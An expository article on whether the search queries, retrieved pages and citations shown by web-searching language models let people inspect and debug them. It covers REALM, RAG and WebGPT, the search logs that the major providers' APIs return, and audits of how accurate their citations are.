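# Visible searches and cited sources as a way to inspect and debug language models

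## How a model searches, answers and cites, and why this was expected to make it understandable

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and early models answered questions from that training alone. Many models now search the web first. They send queries to a search engine, receive pages, write a reply and add citations that link particular sentences to particular pages. The companies that run these systems generally show users at least part of this process. An answer's search record consists of the queries, search results, opened pages and citations that the system displays for it.

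The record of a model's searches and citations is attractive because the rest of the model is hard to inspect. Its inner workings are billions of numbers that nobody can read like text, but its queries are in plain words, and anyone with a browser can open the pages it cites. Researchers who proposed systems that search and cite, from 2020 onwards, expected people to understand and correct them more easily than models that answer from training alone. Whether this holds depends on which pages the model consulted, whether a cited page supports the statement attached to it, whether the statement actually came from that page, and why the model searched as it did.

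### One cited answer from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an example in its documentation for software developers in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model doesn't have to search. In Microsoft's description of a similar tool, the model decides whether to use it, depending on the user's prompt and the developer's settings. Here the model announces a search and issues the query "claude shannon birth date". Software outside the model runs the query and returns the address, title, date of last update and content of Wikipedia's article on Shannon. The content joins the question in the model's context, which is the text the model works from as it writes. The model still predicts words as before, but now it also draws on the Wikipedia text. It writes "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan", with a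 citation that gives the article's address, its title and an extract.

Harder questions take more steps. Besides searching, OpenAI's documentation lists the actions of opening a page and looking for something within it. The instructions for *DR Tulu* (2025), an open research model, allow it to alternate between thinking and searching several times. Each snippet comes back with its own identifier, so a later citation can point to that exact snippet. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that systems built for long investigations increasingly share a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

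In the Shannon example, the extract in Anthropic's citation gives his dates of birth and death and breaks off partway through a list of his professions. It does not include his birthplace, yet the answer names Petoskey. A claim here is one checkable statement together with the citations attached to it, so the answer's sentence makes two claims, one about the date and one about the town. An extract supports a claim if it backs the claim when read by itself. This one supports the date but not the town. The article may mention Petoskey further down, in text that the model received but the extract left out. Or the model might have written Petoskey even without the article.

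### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge on the page

The second possibility is real because training stores facts in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Parametric memory is what a model can state from those weights without reading any document. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave the example of BERT, an earlier model that correctly fills in the missing word in a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom. They objected that such knowledge is implicit, which makes it difficult to determine what a network has stored and where. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that a claim's provenance, meaning whether it actually came from the context or from parametric memory, remains hard to trace when the knowledge is in the weights.

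REALM was a proposal to move some of that knowledge out into documents. For an input x, a component called the retriever scores passages z from Wikipedia and assigns each a probability. A second component predicts the output y from the input and a passage together. The system then adds up the results:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

The first factor is the probability of the output given one passage, and the second is the probability that the retriever assigns to that passage. The full sum covers every passage, but Guu and colleagues kept only the few with the highest scores. Training raises a passage's score whenever the correct output is more probable with that passage than it is on average across passages. The retriever therefore learns to fetch passages that help the prediction, without anyone labeling which ones are good evidence.

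In one test, Guu and colleagues used a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle can be drawn with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. With "Fermat" blanked out, BERT gave the word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM retrieved a passage about 257, another Fermat prime, and given that passage the probability was 1.0. Averaged over the top eight retrieved passages, it was 0.129. A person can use these figures to see which passage raised the probability, and Guu and colleagues presented the method as "more modular and interpretable" than storing everything in the model's weights. They argued that users need to know where an answer came from before they can trust it. They also added an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, so that a prediction could be credited to it when the model needed no retrieved text.

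A few months later, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) extended the idea to models that write free text. The paper's term, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now covers any method that fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's input to produce an answer. The paper's system drew on 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Much like Guu and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues promised that the knowledge the system accesses "can be inspected and interpreted", because it is ordinary text that people can read and edit.

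Results from Lewis and colleagues complicate this promise, though. They had one version of the system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from five retrieved documents, and calculated how much weight each document received for each word. The weight on one document peaked at the word "Sun", since that document mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each book title, however, the weights evened out across the documents. The researchers suspected that the model had already learned the titles. When they gave the opening words to the same underlying model without retrieval, it completed the titles, so a single title had come partly from a retrieved document and partly from the model's memory.

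In the same experiments, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Clues in the documents may have helped with some of these answers, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone. But it does show that a model given documents can do more than copy from them.

Neither system attached citations to its sentences. Standard RAG needs an extra mechanism to do this, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. Their survey of 134 papers sorts these mechanisms by when the system gets its evidence. Among approaches that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve documents before writing, 18% write the answer first and then look for sources to go with it, and 4% retrieve while writing. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. The finished answer, with its numbered links, can look the same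 in every case. Even when retrieval comes first, it can be hard to tell the model's internal knowledge from the retrieved text, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*.

### From a debuggable search engine to a browsing model

The word "debuggable" entered this discussion from work on search engines. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing a search engine's index, its lookup table of words and documents, with a single model that would answer questions directly and cite supporting documents. Metzler and colleagues acknowledged that such a model would be harder to correct. The designers of a classical search engine understand its mechanism, can often predict its results, and can fix a bad one by adding a rule by hand, although such rules are hard to maintain at scale. With a neural network, it is often unclear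 what to change even after someone has identified the problem. They therefore asked that the new model be "interpretable and debuggable as well as controllable". A system is debuggable in this sense if a person can find the step that caused an error, change it and predict the result.

They wanted provenance shown to users wherever possible, but they foresaw a shortcut. A developer could take an ordinary language model and train it to add citations to its answers. Generation and citation would be separate processes, and the two might not match.

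For OpenAI's research system WebGPT, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser and a short list of commands. The model could search Bing, click a link, find a phrase in a page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. After each command it received a new written summary of the browser's state, which was its only memory of what it had done. When the model quoted a passage, the system saved the extract with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved extracts and used them to write its answer.

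The model first learned to copy the commands of people who used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

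Nakano and colleagues claimed three benefits for the references. Judging whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, so the feedback used in training becomes more accurate. It also becomes less noisy, because a clear procedure for checking sources leads labellers to agree more often. The last benefit is the one that matters most here. They called it transparency: WebGPT's way of composing answers is much easier to understand than GPT-3's "since the entire browsing process can be inspected", and users can follow up the sources for themselves. (They also warned that the training rewards references picked to convince the labellers.)

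The first two benefits concern whether the model's statements are supported, and they hold even if nobody learns how the model arrived at them. The transparency claim goes further, because it says that people can learn this too. The claim is well founded for a single session, since the log contains nearly all the text the model had to go on. But someone who inspects the session behind the chosen answer does not see the 63 other sessions whose answers were not chosen.

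Guu and colleagues had recommended REALM's retriever as interpretable, but Nakano and colleagues, who built WebGPT, called that family of methods less interpretable than using a search engine. Both claims are partly right. REALM's formula gives each document a measurable share in the prediction, but its "query" is a list of numbers that no person can read. WebGPT wrote its queries in English and left a record of its clicks, but it placed all its extracts in one context together, so there was no longer a sum over documents that showed how much each had contributed. Today's searching models are much closer to WebGPT than to REALM in this respect.

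### Plausible and faithful explanations

In this field, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. An explanation is an account of why it produced a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either without being the other, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the most dangerous kind. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons, and believes that the account describes how the model worked.

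Readers may well also take a cited source to be the reason for a model's claim, because the citation appears where an author would credit a source. Developers have not always intended citations to show this. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite, a system that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, they stated that their method did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

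Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from their distinction that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasoned would need no explanation. Applied to citations, this means that a reader can check whether the cited page supports the claim but still not know whether the claim came from it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to catch its errors, although the highlighting doesn't reflect how the system works. Citations might likewise help people find mistakes without explaining why the model made them.

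They also distrusted the label "inherently interpretable" and thought it should be tested like any other claim. They thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable, so they asked for ways to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers still have no agreed measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests built on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary from task to task and from model to model.

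### The case for transparency as an argument

People have held the same hope from REALM to today's products, but they rarely set it out in full. As an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The search record is complete: it shows everything the model consulted.
2. The cited pages support the claims attached to them.
3. Those pages produced the claims.
4. A person can understand why the model chose these searches and these pages.
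5. Therefore a person can find the faults in an answer and mend them.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. In the Shannon example, the record might list a result that never reached the model, since newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let the model run code that filters results before they enter the context. The model might mix up the dates in the article and give Shannon's date of death as his date of birth, so that the claim came from the page but the page didn't support it. It might take Petoskey from parametric memory rather than from the article, which happens to agree. Or the citation might be correct in every respect, yet nobody could tell why the model relied on Wikipedia rather than a biography, or why it stopped after one search.

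The conclusion also goes beyond the premises, because fixing a fault requires a part that someone can change. Lewis and colleagues could change the documents their system searched. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the copy that matched the year in question, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the wrong copy, it named 12% correctly in one direction and 4% in the other. Replacing the documents changed the answers largely as expected, without retraining. But the researchers controlled the whole collection. A user who gets a wrong answer from the open web can't replace the documents, and even if they could, a false belief stored in the weights might persist.

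## What the search record shows and what it leaves out

The first premise, that the record shows everything the model consulted, is the easiest to check because providers publish the format of what they return. A developer's program sends a question to the model through an application programming interface (API) and receives the answer with labelled fields for queries, pages and citations. The developer's app then shows its users some or all of this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all return a useful amount, but none returns the full text of the web pages in a form that developers can read, and each omits something that another includes.

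### Retrieved, opened, in the context, cited

Saying that a model "used" a page can mean several different things. Retrieving a page means only that the search engine returned its address, perhaps with a short extract. Opening it means fetching the page itself. Text from the page may or may not enter the model's context. The page is cited if the answer links to it.

These events don't always occur together. A model can cite a page based on its extract in the search results, without opening it. Software can open a long page and pass only a few paragraphs to the model.

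Suppose an answer gives an outdated population for a city. The search may never have returned the page with the latest census, or the software between the search engine and the model may have cut the relevant table. The model may also have had the new figure in its context and written the old one anyway. The sentence and its citation could be identical in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from a record that lists only cited pages. Someone reconstructing the answer most needs to know what was in the context, since the model's only other source was its parametric memory.

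### Google's record of one answer

The example question in Google's guide to an older version of its interface is who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The model answers "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", and adds that this was Spain's record fourth title. The response also lists two search queries, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024". Google calls this list "useful for debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process".

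The claim that visible searches help with debugging is easier to defend than the claim that they help readers understand the model's reasoning. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* (2026), a small set of tests of OpenAI's interface, reports that the model added a year from its training period to its queries, although the tests ran in 2026. Anyone who reads the queries can spot that fault, but it would be hard to guess from the answer. The Euro 2024 list, however, does not show why the model sent a second query that was nearly the same as the first.

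The response then lists two sources, Al Jazeera and UEFA, numbered 0 and 1. A separate list matches parts of the answer to these sources. Each entry gives a part's start and end positions and the numbers of its sources. A developer's program inserts a link at the end position.

In Google's example, the first segment runs from 0 to 85 and is attributed to Al Jazeera, and the second runs from 86 to 210 and is attributed to both sources. But the first sentence has only 56 characters and the whole answer has 126, so a program that followed these numbers would insert the first link after the "r" of "record". The error is probably in the documentation rather than the product, but the link between a claim and its source does depend on a count that users never see. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, a reference for the same fields, measures positions in bytes. An accented letter takes more than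 one byte, so a program that counts characters instead will put later links too far along.

Google now recommends a different interface for new projects. For the same question, Google's current guide shows a response in steps: a short summary of the model's thinking, a search with one query, a search result, and the answer with its citations. The citation positions are nearly right this time, although the second cited passage ends two characters early. The result step contains only display code for a box of search suggestions. The response no longer includes a separate list of sources, so it doesn't show pages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The remark about debugging is also missing from the current guide.

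Google's record has shrunk in another way. With Gemini 2.0 and earlier models, each link came with a score between 0 and 1 for the system's confidence that the source supported the claim. According to Google Cloud, the list of scores is empty from Gemini 2.5 onwards. The reference has a field for retrieved text, but it is for document collections such as a customer's own files. For a web page, the developer gets an address, a title and a domain.

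Sometimes the record may be missing. In a post on Google's developer forum, *billedToolCalls and groundingMetadata missing from generateContent response* (2026), a developer described an answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash that contained the kind of links that only a search produces. Google's log showed one successful search, but the response included neither queries nor sources. The developer believed this happened only when the model searched while thinking, before it began the answer. Google's staff tried to reproduce the problem and got the queries as expected, so this remains one customer's report. *Gemini Interactions API*, the reference for the newer interface, lists a count of searches, which would at least let a developer notice that a search was missing from the record.

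### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's interface returns the cited URLs by default, with their titles and positions. Developers have to request the list of sources, which OpenAI describes as every URL the model consulted and says is often longer than the list of citations. The source list is useful for finding evidence that the model came across but left out of its answer.

But "consulted" may suggest more than the list can show. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, which defines the fields, a source has only an address and a type label. In the same reference, a search of a customer's own files can return the retrieved text and a relevance score, so the format doesn't prevent OpenAI from returning text. Developers can also set how much search material reaches the model. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, the list contained 12 sources in every run, whether this setting was low or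 high. The tests were few and used an older model, but they suggest the length of the list is a poor guide to how much the model read.

Of the three formats, only OpenAI's has separate entries within the search tool for opening a page and for looking for a phrase in it. This helps distinguish pages the model opened from those that only appeared in the results. But some details are optional. A search entry "usually (but not always)" includes its queries, and the entry for an opened page can lack the address, which leaves an inspector unable to tell from that entry which page the model opened. Developers can also restrict the tool to stored copies of pages, in which case the model may have read an older version than the one a reader finds by following the link.

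Anthropic returns the content of the pages in encrypted form, so in the Shannon example the developer receives the Wikipedia article as a long string of unreadable characters. If the conversation continues, the developer's program must send this string back unchanged so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and restore the search results to the model's context. The only page text the developer can read is the extract in each citation, which has at most 150 characters. The example reports 6,039 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, so the model's context may well have included the birthplace, but the record can't confirm it. A person can open the article and look for Petoskey, but it may have changed since the search, and repeating the search may return different pages.

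With Anthropic's basic search tool, every search result enters the context. In versions from February 2026 onwards, Claude filters the results with code by default, on models that support it, to save tokens. If the code kept only sentences with a date in them, it might discard the one about Petoskey, but the article would still appear in the list of results. An inspector therefore has to look at the code's output, rather than the list, to see what the model received.

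A later version, from March 2026, also lets developers leave search calls and results out of the response once code has finished processing them. The response includes them by default. Anthropic explains that the option does not affect the number of tokens, "because Claude reads the code's output rather than these blocks".

| What a developer can read | OpenAI | Google, newer interface | Anthropic |
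|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless the developer excludes filtered searches |
| Pages retrieved but not cited | Addresses, on request | No | Addresses, titles and dates, with the same exception |
| Separate entry for opening a page | Yes, sometimes without the address | No | No |
| Text of web pages | No | No | Up to 150 characters per citation; the rest is encrypted |
| Tie between answer and source | Positions in the answer | Positions in the answer | Citation attached to a piece of the answer |

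People who use an app see what its developer chooses to pass on. OpenAI requires developers to show citations as prominent, clickable links, but that rule doesn't cover the longer list of sources. Google requires developers to display its search suggestions but otherwise lets them decide how to display sources. Two apps could therefore send the same question to the same model and show their users quite different records. A provider's own app can also show more than its API returns. In limited testing for *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw far more website visits in OpenAI's app than in its API data.

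### Counting the uncited pages

The main part of that study measured how many of the pages in a search log an answer leaves without credit. Strauss and colleagues used 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and compare the replies. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini, and Sonar, from the AI search company Perplexity. For each answer, the researchers calculated an attribution gap:

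attribution gap = relevant pages in the search log − pages cited in the answer

They counted each page once and removed numbered citations that pointed to nothing, along with links to pages that were not in the log. They couldn't see which pages a model had found relevant, so they treated every page in the log as relevant, assuming the provider had already filtered out the irrelevant ones.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
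|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected gap for a standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that puts the three families on a more equal footing. It assumes a question about current affairs, five search results and an answer of about 2,100 characters, and multiplies two quantities:

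expected gap = P(gap > 0) × E(gap | gap > 0)

The expected gap is the probability that an answer leaves any page uncited, multiplied by the average number of uncited pages when it does. For Gemini the probability was 70.3%, so an expected gap of 3.04 implies about 4.3 uncited pages in the answers that had any. Sonar left at least one page uncited in 99.3% of answers, but the average in those answers was only about three. GPT-4o left at least one page uncited in 10.5% of answers.

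On these figures, GPT-4o appears to credit its sources far better than the other models. Strauss and colleagues think it more likely that OpenAI's logs left out pages the model had read. If a log contains only the pages that the answer cites, the gap is zero no matter how many others the model read. In their data, 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, though they acknowledge that the model may have written some of those addresses from memory. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Return Web Search results as plaintext* (2025), fits their explanation, complaining that the API seemed to return only the answer and the addresses it cited. OpenAI has since documented the fuller list of sources, so a repeat of the study might well find a larger gap for its models simply because OpenAI now discloses more.

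The 92% figure for Gemini also calls for caution, because Strauss and colleagues counted only links and numbered references in the text of the answer. Google's older format delivered citations in separate fields for the developer's program to insert, so some of those answers may have had citations that the count missed.

A log can also include pages that contributed nothing, so a gap of three does not mean that the model used material from three pages without citing them. The researchers call the gap "exploitation" because they are mainly concerned with the income of publishers, who lose visitors when an answer does not link to them. The uncited pages also matter to someone inspecting an answer, because they may contain evidence against it or the real source of a claim that the model credited to a different page.

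Every model had its search function switched on, but 15.6% of answers came with no pages at all. These answers are even harder to interpret, because the log is empty whether the model relied on parametric memory or ran a search that the provider did not disclose.

Because each question went to two models, Strauss and colleagues could also estimate how many extra citations a model gave for each extra page in its log, relative to its opponent. This rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied more among models from one company than between companies. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning, for example, had a rate of 0.44, while a version of Sonar Pro had a rate of 0.19. The researchers concluded that low citation rates come from design choices, not technical limits. The spread within a single company supports that conclusion, though they did not test whether the additional citations were accurate.

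### A standard log, and reasons to withhold one

Strauss and colleagues want every provider to return the same kind of log, covering each step from query to citation. They would build it on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a piece of software does. Each page would keep a relevance score from the search software and an identifier, typically a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the page's address or file), from retrieval through to the final response. Anyone with the log could then list the pages the model received, check which ones the answer cited, and look for high-scoring pages it did not cite. Tools that record this information already exist, so the researchers think the main obstacle is persuading providers to adopt a common format.

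A standard like this would make comparisons between providers much fairer, but it would be less help to a person trying to reconstruct one answer. A hash of an address identifies a page but not the version that the model read. A hash of the text could confirm that a saved copy is the right one, but only if somebody saved it. The search software calculates the relevance score before the model writes anything, so the score can't measure how much the page influenced the answer. Where code filters the results, the log would also need an entry for the remaining text.

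Providers may have good reasons to withhold some of this. Returning whole pages to every developer would mean redistributing publishers' text, and hashes are attractive partly because they allow checks without revealing that text. Anthropic may encrypt page content for the same reason, although its documentation covers only how the encrypted field works. Some customers also don't want so much data, and Anthropic offers its option to drop search results for automated tasks that don't need them.

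Developers also have financial and legal reasons to withhold a full log. Publishers could use one to see how often a model draws on their pages, which they need to know to charge for it. It could also serve as evidence in a dispute. Strauss and colleagues note that the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 over its use of BBC content in searches. They accept that developers may be reluctant to disclose more without some protection from liability, or before their systems become more reliable. But they expect that customers in law, medicine and finance, who increasingly require guarantees about where information came from, would pay more for a fuller record.

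## Whether the cited page supports the statement

The second premise is that the cited pages support the claims they are cited for. A reader can test this by comparing the answer with the page, without the fuller log that providers withhold. The test also requires an agreed definition of support, because careful people can disagree about whether a page supports a sentence.

### The "according to" test

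Many researchers use the definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source P with it and a "generic hearer" would accept the sentence "According to P, s". An ordinary reader's acceptance is a looser standard than strict logic.

In one of their examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month his first solo album was released, November 1968. It supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out the age. A harder example is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558. But the reader must also know that these films make up the trilogy,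 and assume that all three running times are for the cinema versions.

Many sentences can't be checked until their meaning is clear. "He was 25 years old" can be checked only if the conversation shows who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked raters whether they understood a statement before showing them the source, since people who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what the statement leaves out. The raters then accepted the statement only if the source supported every part of it, and rejected it for misleading wording or a slightly changed detail.

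The test does not measure whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures, so a claim copied accurately from a hoax would pass.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this definition to score whole answers. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues counted nearly every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims:

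recall = fully supported claims ÷ all claims about the world

precision = (full + partial) ÷ all citations

Here "full" is the number of citations that support their whole claim, and "partial" is the number that support only part of it. A partial citation counts only if the claim's citations together support the whole claim and none does so alone.

Suppose a model writes five sentences about an invented bridge and cites six pages, A to F.

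| Claim | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | The opening date, 1932 | Yes | A |
| It is longer than the Marsh Bridge. | B, C | The length of one bridge in B and of the other in C | Yes, by both together | B, C |
| Ada Moss designed it. | D | Another engineer's name | No | None |
| It was closed from March to June 2019. | E, F | Both months in E, only March in F | Yes | E |
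| It carries 20,000 vehicles a day. | None | | No | None |

The citations fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Pages A and E give full support and pages B and C give partial support, so four of the six pages count and precision is 67%. Page F doesn't count because page E already supports the whole claim.

Each score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A model that cited every page on the web for every claim would have high recall and very low precision. If a model gave one correct citation and left twenty other claims uncited, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be low.

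### Human raters and entailment checkers

Liu and colleagues relied on 34 human raters, a method too slow and expensive for routine testing. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the scoring with an entailment checker, a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions, which the system under test answers while citing 100-word passages from a fixed collection.

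For each sentence, ALCE joins the cited passages and uses the checker to test whether the sentence follows from them. If it does, the sentence counts towards recall. ALCE then tests each citation of a supported sentence. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages together do.

A checker that made no mistakes would give the bridge answer the same scores as before. Removing B or C would leave the comparison of lengths unsupported, so both citations count, while F is irrelevant. But Gao and colleagues' human raters used a more generous rule, accepting any citation that backed at least part of a supported sentence. Under that rule F counts too, and precision rises to 83%.

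Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't detect partial support. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The checker and the raters agreed more closely on average scores than on individual judgements. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's recall was 74.7% according to the raters and 75.3% according to the checker. But when the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest checker score, recall rose to 83.9% according to the checker and only 79.3% according to the raters. A developer who uses a checker to improve a system therefore needs a different way to measure the improvement.

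Sentences with several claims cause further disagreement. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, one of which supports the whole sentence while the other supports only one of its claims. ALCE marks the narrower citation as redundant, although a human author might reasonably have included it. *ALiiCE* avoids this by splitting sentences into claims and scoring each one. It also notes that several passages joined together can exceed a checker's length limit, so some of the evidence goes unchecked.

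Human raters also have trouble judging paraphrases. If a page reports that a drug may reduce pain and the answer drops the "may", a strict rater would reject the claim and a lenient one might accept it. When a claim combines facts from different pages, raters also have to decide whether the facts are comparable. If an answer compares the lengths of two bridges, for instance, they have to check whether both figures include the approach roads. And if the citation leads to a long page, one rater may find the relevant sentence while another misses it.

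Researchers have since begun to replace specialised checkers with general language models, which are more flexible. Human evaluation is still the gold standard, according to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field.

### Citing the exact words

ALCE avoids the problem of long pages by using short passages, but commercial systems generally cite whole pages. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting readers highlight the words they want to check. The system rewrites the highlighted words so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", then finds the source text that supports the rewritten claim.

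Showing readers only the extracts that support a given fact could save them a great deal of time. Using news summaries that people had matched to their sources by hand, Hirsch and colleagues estimated that checking one fact means reading about 4,680 characters in whole documents, but only 128 in the relevant extracts. Extracts for the entire sentence would come to 231 characters, so narrowing the request to one fact reduces the reading by 45%.

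Those figures hold only if the system finds the right extracts, and often it doesn't. In automatic checks of answers to questions, complete documents supported 71% of facts and the extracts supported 65%. The drop was much larger for news summaries, from 85% to 50%. When the researchers checked 20 examples of each kind by hand, the drop for summaries was larger still, from 92% to 39%.

The extracts often lacked context. One supported a claim about the issues raised at a hearing but did not mention that the hearing concerned the Supreme Court. Anthropic's extract about Claude Shannon supported his date of birth but not the town. In such cases the reader has to go back to the full page.

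### Audits from 2023 to 2026

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four commercial systems: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). The researchers suspected that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with less relevant material.

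Newer audits include deep research agents, systems that search many times and then write a long report. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, asked nine public systems 303 questions, some on debated issues and others from experts in various fields. A language model then judged whether each source supported each statement, about 80,000 judgements in all. These are the results for the deep research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary search, as of August 27, 2025:

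| System | Citations whose page supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5 has both the best and the worst citation accuracy in the table, so how a company sets up its search can matter as much as the model. But the exact figures may be unreliable. The judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human raters on 100 examples, and the paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while the table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile, because if almost none of its relevant statements had a supporting source, most of its accurate citations must have been attached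 to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its citations led to relevant pages, but only 48% supported the facts. Among the commercial models, the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

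More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. Their scoring may also account for some of the drop. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. Longer reports may contain more such sentences.

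Both of these audits judged each page separately. In the bridge answer, neither B nor C alone supports the comparison of lengths, so only A and E would pass and the score would be 33%. The same answer gets 67% under Liu and colleagues' rule and 83% under the rule Gao and colleagues gave their raters. The lower percentages in some newer work are therefore not enough to conclude that citations have become less accurate since 2023.

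For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants, collected in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The report suggests this may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters without linking to them, so Gemini might do better on ordinary questions.

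The study also includes one of the few direct comparisons over time. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant problem of any kind, including factual errors, fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

Short summaries may be easier to cite correctly than long reports. An analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*).

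An audit usually records one answer per question, but a system may cite different pages when someone repeats the question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that earlier research on citation quality did not measure this variation. Small differences between systems may therefore be due to chance.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A low score can come from different faults. The claim may have no citation, the web address may be invented, the page may exist but not support the claim, or the page may support the claim but be wrong. A reader who checks only the search record, without opening any pages, can reliably detect only the missing citation.

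Readers can easily overlook even a missing citation. In the BBC/EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, but many included phrases such as "according to CBC News" that could pass for a citation. Perplexity named five supposed children of Vladimir Putin without citing a source. Because the same answer later cited CBC, CBC's reviewer worried that readers would think the names came from there.

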